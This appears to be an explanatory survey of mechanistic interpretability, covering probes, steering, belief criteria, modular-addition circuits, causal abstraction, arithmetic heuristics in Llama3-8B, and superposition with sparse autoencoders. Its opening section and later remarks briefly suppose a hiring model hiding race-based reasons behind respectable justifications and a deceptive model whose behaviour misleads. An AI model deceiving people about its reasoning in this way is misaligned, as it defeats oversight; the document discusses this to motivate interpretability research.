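# Whether the behaviour of neural networks can be broken down into readable features, beliefs and goals

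## What it means to read a feature, a belief or a goal off a network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained neural network is doing. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers automatically, through small corrections over a large body of data, and nobody specifies how the network should do its task. Engineers can therefore build a system that plays chess or writes code without knowing how it does either. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the answer in the network's internal workings. They tend to explain its behaviour in terms of features it detects, beliefs it holds and goals it pursues.

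Whether such names refer to anything real matters in practice. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. The model could give a respectable justification for every recommendation even if race or gender determined it, and only examining the model's internals would reveal the mismatch. Similarly, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that lying is usually defined as contradicting one's own belief, so a lie detector that works from a network's internals requires the network to have beliefs.

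Neural networks are hard to understand even though researchers can inspect every number in them, rerun any experiment exactly and change any part at will. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe but still not understand the weather. On their account, features resemble subatomic particles in that researchers posit them to explain observed behaviour.

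### The numbers inside a language model

A network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes the activations as it processes each input, so they change from one input to the next.

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Herrmann and Levinstein use the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then processes each token's vector separately. Each layer reads the running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. The model then computes a probability for each possible next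 token, high for "Louisiana" and low for "aardvark". It computes these probabilities from only the final vector at the last token, so any information that affects the prediction has to reach that vector.

In real models the activation vector has thousands of entries. A common hypothesis is that the network represents a property as a fixed direction in the space of these vectors, and that the property is present to the degree that the activation points in that direction. Under a further hypothesis, called superposition, a network represents more properties this way than it has neurons. To look for a direction, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations alone.

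Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network registers that a passage is about cats and, for simplicity, that its activations have only three entries. She runs many passages through the network, records the activations, labels each passage herself and trains a probe to predict the labels from the activations. Training yields the direction *w* = (1, −1, 1) and an offset of −1. To score a new passage, the probe takes the dot product of the activation and *w*, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, and then adds the offset. A passage with the activation (2, −1, 1) scores 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns into a probability of about 95 per cent. A passage with the activation (0, 1, 0) scores −1 − 1 = −2, or about 12 per cent. The probe receives only the activations, not the text, so if it does well on passages outside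 its training set, the activations carry information about cats in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Adding *w* to the second activation gives (1, 0, 1), which raises the score to 1 and the probability to 73 per cent. This proves nothing yet, because the arithmetic guarantees that the probe's output will change. We still need to see what the rest of the network does with the altered vector, and in particular whether the model starts writing about cats. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or a weight, made to see what changes downstream. Steering is an intervention that adds a direction to shift behaviour, as here. Researchers also delete a direction from an activation, or replace one activation with another recorded on a different input.

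The literature uses "feature" loosely, sometimes for the direction or neuron inside the model and sometimes for the property in the world. Williams and colleagues use a distinction from philosophy to separate the two, calling the internal item the vehicle of a representation and what it represents the content. It is safest to keep "feature" for the content and to speak of the direction or neuron that represents it.

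### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

If the cat direction passes all these tests, a researcher has learned that the concept *cat* is active, but not whether the network represents the cat as being on the mat, let alone whether the network has the goal of getting the cat there.

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, bases a research programme on the difference between conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, and propositional interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and attitudes to it include belief, desire and subjective probability. Chalmers argues that identifying concepts is not enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing *kill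 humans* or *don't kill humans*. Identifying the proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents a war might believe that the war has broken out or might have the war as its goal, and anyone responsible for the system would want to know which.

One can make three different claims about a network: that a concept is active in it, that it represents a proposition as true, and that it pursues an outcome. The second and third each need evidence that the claim before does not supply. The step from concepts to propositions, at least, can be tested by experiment. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues in which one probe picks out names in a text, another picks out countries, and a third determines which name the network has bound to which country. Together they produce statements like "Greg lives in Italy". The setting is a regimented toy world, but the method recovers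 a proposition from its parts instead of needing a new probe for each proposition.

The prospects look worse for attitudes such as beliefs and goals, because someone must supply the right labels to train a probe. If a belief is about a plain fact, the fact itself can serve as the label. But there is usually no independent record of a network's goals, and Chalmers doubts that probing can be extended to goals without one.

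Chalmers generalises attitudes such as belief and desire so that we can ascribe them to a system without settling whether it has a mind. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This gets around the objection that a network has no mind and so cannot believe or want anything. In the same spirit, we can define beliefs and goals without implying consciousness. A belief is a state that represents something as being so and guides behaviour accordingly, and a goal is a state that represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it across changing circumstances.

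The long-term goal is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which a second system takes the full computational description of a network and records its attitudes as they come and go. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the new goal of making that move, then the move. A complete log is impossible, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, which in a network would be in the activations, and leaving out the dormant ones stored in the weights. He would also like the log to show reasons by linking earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce. No current method comes close to this, and he expects the work to take decades.

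### Information and use

What makes a pattern of activations represent cats, or anything else? Philosophers have several rival theories of how mental states get their content, and Chalmers finds two ideas in most of them.

One idea is that a state represents what it carries information about, meaning whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. Neurons in the visual system, for example, represent edges because they fire when edges are present. The other idea is based on use, so that a state represents whatever it directs further processing and behaviour towards. The standard example is desire. A system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

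Two experimental tools test for information and use. A probe tests information, because it checks what an activation correlates with. An intervention tests use, because it checks what the activation brings about. Neither is enough alone. Correlations are easy to find in a vector with thousands of entries, and a probe may extract something that the network itself never uses. Use often fails to settle what an activation represents, since different representations could have produced the same effect on the output. Chalmers reports that theories of content increasingly appeal to both, and experimenters have good reason to do the same. Jacqueline Harding, a philosopher whose criteria for representation Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, adds that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent.

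### Four conditions for belief

For belief, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal representation should meet. All four come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

Accuracy requires that the beliefs researchers decode from a model be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs should be part of why the model performs well. If they are not, something else explains its success, and attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. Accuracy is hard to test because the test questions must be settled and uncontroversial, and on such questions truth coincides with many other properties. The same labels would also fit "accepted by most Westerners" or "easy to verify online".

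The coherence condition requires the decoded beliefs to be logically consistent. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent its negation as false. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the decoded belief, and the method should also work on compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check much of this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is certainly even or odd. Coherence alone is not enough to show that a method tracks truth, because "accepted by most Westerners" is also a fairly coherent property.

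Uniformity means that one decoding scheme works across subjects. The condition fails if truth lies along one direction for sentences about cities and the reverse direction for sentences about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the interpreter's convenience. A network that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in a sense, but it would have no single representation for anyone to read.

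The use condition requires that the model rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to say. Consider a toy model whose activations have two dimensions, with true sentences lying further along an arrow than false ones. The model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. When a user asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, it recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then pushes the activation for that sentence back towards the false end. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it used the representation as a belief. The test is harder to run on real models, because a belief's effects depend on everything else in the system. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would behave quite differently.

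Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a representation could meet all four conditions fairly well and still not be a belief. It could instead be what philosophers call an acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept that the client is innocent. Acceptances guide output, cohere with one another to some degree and turn up in every domain, but they shift with the practical stakes, whereas beliefs respond to evidence. Detecting this difference requires watching the system across many situations, and a standard probe is trained on a list of true and false sentences, so it cannot detect it. The objection seems right as far as it goes. It shows that the range of contexts in the experiment matters as much as the probe's score,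 not that probes are useless.

### Inner states or best predictions

Everything so far has assumed that a belief, if a network has one, is an identifiable state inside it. Friedman and Duede call this the representationalist approach, on which believing something means having an inner state that carries information, has content that can be assessed as true or false, and plays the right causal role. Such states may be easy to find in some language agents, programs built around a language model, because these agents keep a running memory in plain English. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) proposes sentences in that memory as the best candidates for the agent's beliefs and desires. But the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that some networks store information in a way that rules out separate beliefs.

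Interpretationists deny that an inner state of this kind is required. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom *AI Wellbeing* quotes, holds that a thing is a believer "in the fullest sense" if one can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it wants certain things and acts sensibly on what it believes. Goldstein and Lederman stated the view more precisely in 2025. On their version, a system has a given set of beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from this definition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The standard is low in some respects. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that very simple creatures could meet it, and that it requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

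The dispute goes back at least to the 1970s, when Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter every physical fact about the stranger. Lewis's case was a thought experiment, but researchers have nearly that much access to a network, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside it. They also think the behavioural evidence is poor. Offering a person bets can reveal what they believe, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model's apparent beliefs shift easily with the surrounding text, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. A rational-agent hypothesis that fits one conversation may therefore fail in the next.

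Friedman and Duede draw nearly the opposite lesson. They want careful study of behaviour across varied conversations to come first. They say, borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would conclude that flight exists. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question into two parts, internal representations and dispositions to act, and examine both.

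Researchers can run the experiments without choosing between representationalism and interpretationism, but the choice affects what a result means. If a thorough search of a model finds no truth direction, a representationalist has lost a candidate belief, while an interpretationist can still attribute beliefs to the model as long as they predict its behaviour. If the predictions hold only in familiar settings, both have a problem. On either view, the question of inner states remains somewhat urgent for safety work, because a deceptive system's ordinary behaviour suggests the wrong hypothesis.

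### Four tests

The same four tests can be applied to any claim to have found a feature, a belief or a goal in a network, whichever view of belief one prefers. All four are applied to each of the ten cases that follow, which range from networks of a few neurons to the language models of 2026.

1. Decoding: can researchers recover the item from the network's activations or weights, on inputs that played no part in building the decoder? Success shows that the information is there. It does not show that the network draws on it.
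2. Intervention: when researchers change the item, does behaviour change as the label predicts? Adding the cat direction should produce text about cats. If it produces gibberish, the direction does something, but the label has earned no support.
3. Generality: does the label still fit in new contexts, such as negated sentences, other subjects, different wording or higher stakes? Coherence and uniformity belong here, and so does the difference between believing and merely accepting.
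4. The share left unexplained: once the item has explained all it can, how much of the behaviour remains? Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions contain nothing like this, because they concern whether a given representation counts as a belief. A direction could pass the other three tests perfectly and still account for a sliver of what the network does. Matching the network's outputs does not settle the matter either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold an explanation to a stricter standard, on which its intermediate steps must also match the network's own, layer by layer.

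## Small networks whose every weight is known

The four tests are easiest to apply to a network that is small enough to examine completely and does something its examiners already understand. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. The study used the equivalent of a 113-hour clock.

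The network was a transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, with only one layer and 512 neurons (units that each compute a single number). It took in two numbers and an equals sign and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and held back the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised a list. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-back sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The finished network evidently had a general method, and the researchers set out to work out what it was from the weights.

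### Addition by rotation

The method turns numbers into angles. Imagine the numbers spaced evenly round a circle, so that each number *a* becomes the point (cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), where *w* is the angle between one number and the next. On a 12-hour clock *w* is 30 degrees. The network's first set of weights makes this conversion. The attention heads and the neurons then combine the two points, using identities from school trigonometry:

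cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The output weights apply one more identity to give each candidate answer *c* its score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the top score.

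On the 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, or (−1, 0). The cosine of the sum is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The candidate 2 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

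With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours are much closer together, and an answer off by one would score 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using five circles and adding up their scores. Each circle has the numbers in a different order, because an increase of one moves the point by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places instead of one. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer totals 5. An answer off by one scores 0.71 on the circle with steps of 14 but less than zero on the other four, for a total of about −2.

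None of the parts in this explanation is a symbol. The network has no neuron for 8 and no carrying of digits. It represents 8 as a position on each of five circles, and the intermediate results are also angles, which vary continuously. Someone who searched the network for digits and carries would have come away thinking that it had no method at all. The cat direction of the previous section was a single line through activation space, but one line gives only one coordinate of a circle, so the natural unit here is a pair of directions. (Curved features turn up in language models too.)

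### How well the account holds up

The components of the formulas can be found inside the network. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, with less than 0.55 per cent left over. Along each direction, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) reproduces 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the neuron activations, a measure called variance explained. The formula for the scores explains 95 per cent of their variance, which is impressive because it has only five adjustable coefficients and there are about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of *a*, *b* and *c*.

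When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose sharply. When they removed everything except those frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent. Deleting the ten directions from the neuron activations left the network worse than random guessing. So the network depends on the parts that the formula describes, and the rest interferes slightly with its performance.

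The account also applies to earlier stages of training, which were not used to discover it. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network's performance depended on the five frequencies in earlier snapshots. The rotation method grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the error on held-back sums barely changed. The sudden improvement on those sums came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone observing only the network's behaviour would therefore have missed the new method while it was forming. The findings broadly carried over to networks with more layers, other clock sizes and other amounts of training data.

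Even this network is not fully explained. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounts for at least 85 per cent of the variance, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raises the loss by only 3 per cent. No formula this simple fits the other 79 neurons as well. The analysis took a lot of manual work, and it does not predict when grokking will happen.

Later work suggests that this was a favourable case. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, since not all of them have a neat algorithm to look for. According to *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), even modular addition in transformers is still not fully understood, particularly in theory. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*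 (2024) reports that networks whose weights take only two or three values learn algorithms similar to those of ordinary networks and are, if anything, harder to interpret.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that master the same task can use different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small networks on modular addition, this time with 59 numbers. They found that some networks used the rotation method, which the researchers call the clock, while others used a method nobody had described before, which they call the pizza.

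Both methods begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The clock then multiplies coordinates of the two points, as in the identities above, while the pizza takes the midpoint between them. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1, directly opposite 7. Both pairs sum to 2, and every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, and the region closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. The network only has to determine which pair of slices the midpoint is in.

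The pizza method suits a network that is bad at multiplying. Its main ingredient is the absolute value, which ordinary neurons produce easily, and the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t* does the rest by doubling the midpoint's angle. The weakness is that midpoints near the centre of the circle are hard to classify. If two numbers sit on opposite sides, their midpoint is the centre itself, whatever their sum. In the formula for the score this appears as an extra factor, |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which shrinks as the two inputs move apart. The effect is easy to see on the 12-hour clock:

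| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score for that answer | Pizza score for that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 + 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Each circle in a pizza network handles some pairs of inputs poorly, so the network uses several circles that work better for different pairs. One such network was 32.8 per cent accurate when researchers left it only one circle and 91.4 per cent accurate when they left it three.

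Both kinds of network answer every sum correctly, but they differ in how they score the correct answer. In a network without working attention, that score depended heavily on the distance between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts, while in a standard transformer it mostly did not. The researchers also changed each input's vector slightly and measured the effect on the scores. The pizza method uses only the average of the two inputs, so changing either one should have the same effect, whereas in the clock method the effect of changing one depends on the other. The two effects had a similarity of 0.99 in the network without working attention and 0.33 in the standard one, on a scale where 1 means identical.

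A wrong explanation can fit a network's scores fairly well. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the first network's scores, but the clock formula, which was wrong for that network, still explained about 75 per cent. A researcher who had thought only of the clock could have reported it as a fairly successful explanation and attributed the remaining variance to noise.

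Which method a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues built networks in which they could adjust the strength of attention. As they increased it, the learned method changed abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before the change occurred. Many networks, however, learned neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed the researchers' strict test for circular representations, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for future study. The famous explanation of modular addition is therefore correct for the networks it describes but does not cover how networks in general add.

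### Many explanations of one network

The clock and pizza algorithms are found in different networks, and measurements can tell them apart. It is harder when a single network supports several explanations at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation.

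Their main example computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. Exclusive-or can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. An explanation has to specify which steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out.

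The researchers searched in two ways. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute exclusive-or when the rest of the network is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates such that each gate's output followed from the gates before it. They found 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit, not counting trivial relabellings such as swapping 0 and 1.

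One could object that this search is too lenient, because a part that can do the job alone isn't necessarily the part that does it in the intact network. The other, stricter search starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under intervention. If changing a step in the algorithm would flip the answer, changing the corresponding neurons must flip the network's answer too. The researchers tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways in total to match them to the network.

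As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one explanation under the stricter search. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These results from toy problems may not carry over to language models, but anyone who claims that the problem disappears with size would need to explain why.

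### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The stricter search relies on causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. One hypothesis is that it first works out whether the first pair matches. To test this, a researcher runs the network on one input, records the activations that are thought to hold this intermediate result, and copies them into a run on another input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now base its answer on the first pair from the first input and the second pair from the second input. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted answer.

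The verdict may not be stored in any particular neuron, so researchers first translate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of these, and translate back. They call the translation an alignment map, and it is usually linear, which amounts to rotating the axes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The network must preserve all the information about its input in every layer, every output must be reachable from every layer, there must be enough neurons to match the steps of the algorithm, and the possible inputs must be countable.

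In the proof, if every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them. The map can then compute the result of the algorithm's intermediate step for that input and, after the swap, output an activation that makes the rest of the network produce the required answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network supplies little more than a record of the input and a way of producing outputs.

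The experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and sentences in which two people find something and one of them gives it to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The two smallest models never learn to do this, and a model with random weights cannot do it. Yet with a flexible non-linear map, a simple algorithm for the task matched the randomly initialised models of every size with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, although these models do not satisfy the theorem's assumption that the network solves the task. Because the models were untrained, the match cannot reflect anything they had learned.

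Flexible maps can also make a finding that looks genuine disappear. On the matching task, linear maps found the intermediate result in the early layers of a trained network but did much worse in the third layer. Non-linear maps fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the difference between layers was lost.

### Choosing between explanations

Researchers can restrict the map by requiring it to be linear, preferring simpler explanations, or keeping whichever explanation is most useful. Each of these helps to some extent.

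In the recipient task, the accuracy of linear maps on the largest Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to think the relevant information is encoded linearly, but they cannot justify this view formally. Requiring maps to be linear also presupposes how networks encode features, which is one of the questions under investigation. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task. The 159 fits for exclusive-or needed no elaborate change of coordinates, so banning such changes would not reduce them to one.

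Simplicity is more useful for comparing networks than for choosing one explanation. In the Pythia experiments, the map needed for a perfect fit became simpler during training, so its complexity reflects something real about what the network has learned. But there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and researchers who worked on probes argued over the same trade-off for years without settling it. For exclusive-or, Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they question why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

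Judging explanations by their usefulness changes the goal. If an explanation lets us predict and control a network, perhaps it does not matter that others would do so equally well. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. Whether usefulness is enough depends on what the explanation is for. An intervention may work by activating a normally inactive pathway, which gives control over the network without revealing how it ordinarily works. That would be enough for an engineer who wants to change an output, but it should not satisfy someone who wants to know whether the network's ordinary reasoning is honest.

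The generality test seems more informative than any of these. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, the fit broke down, as one would expect if the map had memorised its answers. The clock and the pizza could be told apart because they predict different scores for the same correct answers. Exclusive-or, by contrast, has only four pairs of inputs and a yes-or-no output, so rival explanations can differ in very few of their predictions. Consistent with this, networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. The account of modular addition is more convincing because it had to fit over a million scores with a handful of coefficients. This doesn't prove that no other account would fit, but a demanding set of predictions is clearly more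 valuable than full access to the weights.

### Addition in language models

Language models also do arithmetic, although nobody trains them only for that. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four of them do it, focusing on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The prompts were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each operand and answer was small enough to be a single token.

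To find the parts that matter, the researchers replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation on a different sum, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. A few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position. From about halfway through the model's layers, the neurons at that position build up the answer. A linear probe could read the answer there only from layer 16 onwards. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the circuit still accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough.

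Each of these neurons seems to follow a crude rule. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, or when it falls within a certain interval. No single rule gives the answer, but rules of different kinds can narrow it down quickly. Suppose that one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get support from both, and a few more rules would pick out 158. The researchers call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics", because the rules work side by side in no particular order. (Others have proposed a similar account of a network that plays Othello.)

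Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on sums where the rule applies, and by less on other sums. The account predicts a partial drop, since the remaining rules still favour the right answer. In a more demanding experiment, the researchers used each sum's operands and result to work out which rules ought to matter for it, and removed the corresponding neurons. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, whose training history is public, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. They found no sign of an earlier method that the rules had replaced.

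The account is less successful at explaining mistakes. The researchers thought the model might fail on sums to which too few rules apply, but the sums it got wrong had more applicable rules on average than the ones it got right. The rules' combined push towards the correct answer was weaker on the sums it got wrong, but only slightly.

This understanding is looser than that of the modular-addition network, because it consists of a long list of tendencies rather than a formula for the scores. The researchers chose the types of rule after looking at many neurons, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the sums that activated it overlapped with the sums the rule covers by more than a threshold of 0.6. They could classify 91 per cent of the important neurons this way, but with enough types of rule and a tolerant threshold, many neurons will match at least one. The knockout experiments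 partly answer this worry, because the labels did predict which sums the model would do worse on. Still, a different set of rule types might have worked as well. Zhou and colleagues in 2024 described addition in language models in terms of periodic features, much like the circles above, and Nikankin and colleagues regard those features as one part of a larger mechanism.

The 96 per cent figure covers only sums that the model answered correctly, not all of its arithmetic. All four models also treat a number like 226 as a single token, so the result may not extend to models that read one digit at a time. Such a model might well learn something closer to the column-by-column addition that children learn, which requires separate digits.

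## Dictionaries of features in language models

The arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B each seemed to follow one crude rule, but many neurons in language models have no such pattern on ordinary text. In a small model that the AI company Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. For several years the usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for superposition.

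### Three features in two dimensions

A network with only two neurons might need to represent three features, A, B and C. Only two directions can be perpendicular to each other in two dimensions, so the network spaces all three evenly, 120 degrees apart. A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions. To read a feature off the activation, we take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, as with the cat probe.

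The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. This is their interference, or how much one feature changes the reading for another. Because the interference is negative, the network can remove much of it by setting negative readings to zero, which many neurons already do.

| Features present | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
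| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is present alone. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out, giving the same result as when none is present. The neurons are also hard to interpret because neither corresponds to a single feature. The first rises for A and falls for B and C, and the second rises for B and falls for C.

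Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is present in one input in 100, independently of the others, interference affects about 1 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature, compared with 57 per cent if each is present half the time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues confirmed the pattern in small networks they trained for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The networks represented more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare, and otherwise kept only as many features as dimensions.

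Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a network could use many more than 4,096 directions with little interference between any two. The interference still adds up if hundreds of thousands of features are present at once. Superposition therefore works only if each input involves a small share of the features, and the main method for separating the features relies on this assumption.

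### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, every activation is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover that list from the activations alone. A typical one, used by Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, takes activations with 512 entries from Pythia-70m, a small language model, and has a dictionary of 8,192 directions.

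The encoder comes first. It subtracts a fixed offset *d* from the activation *x*, multiplies the result by a matrix *E* and adds a second offset *e*. This gives every dictionary entry a score, by the same arithmetic as a probe, 8,192 times over. A sparsity rule then keeps the *k* highest scores, 64 for instance, and sets the others to zero:

*f* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *d*) + *e*)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from what remains. Each dictionary entry has its own direction of length 1, stored as a column of a matrix *D*. The decoder multiplies each direction by its score, adds up the results and puts back the offset:

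*x̂* = *Df* + *d*

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss, which is the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*, averaged over many activations. Older versions have no fixed *k*. They set negative scores to zero and add to the loss a penalty that grows with the sum of the scores. This penalty also pushes most scores to zero.

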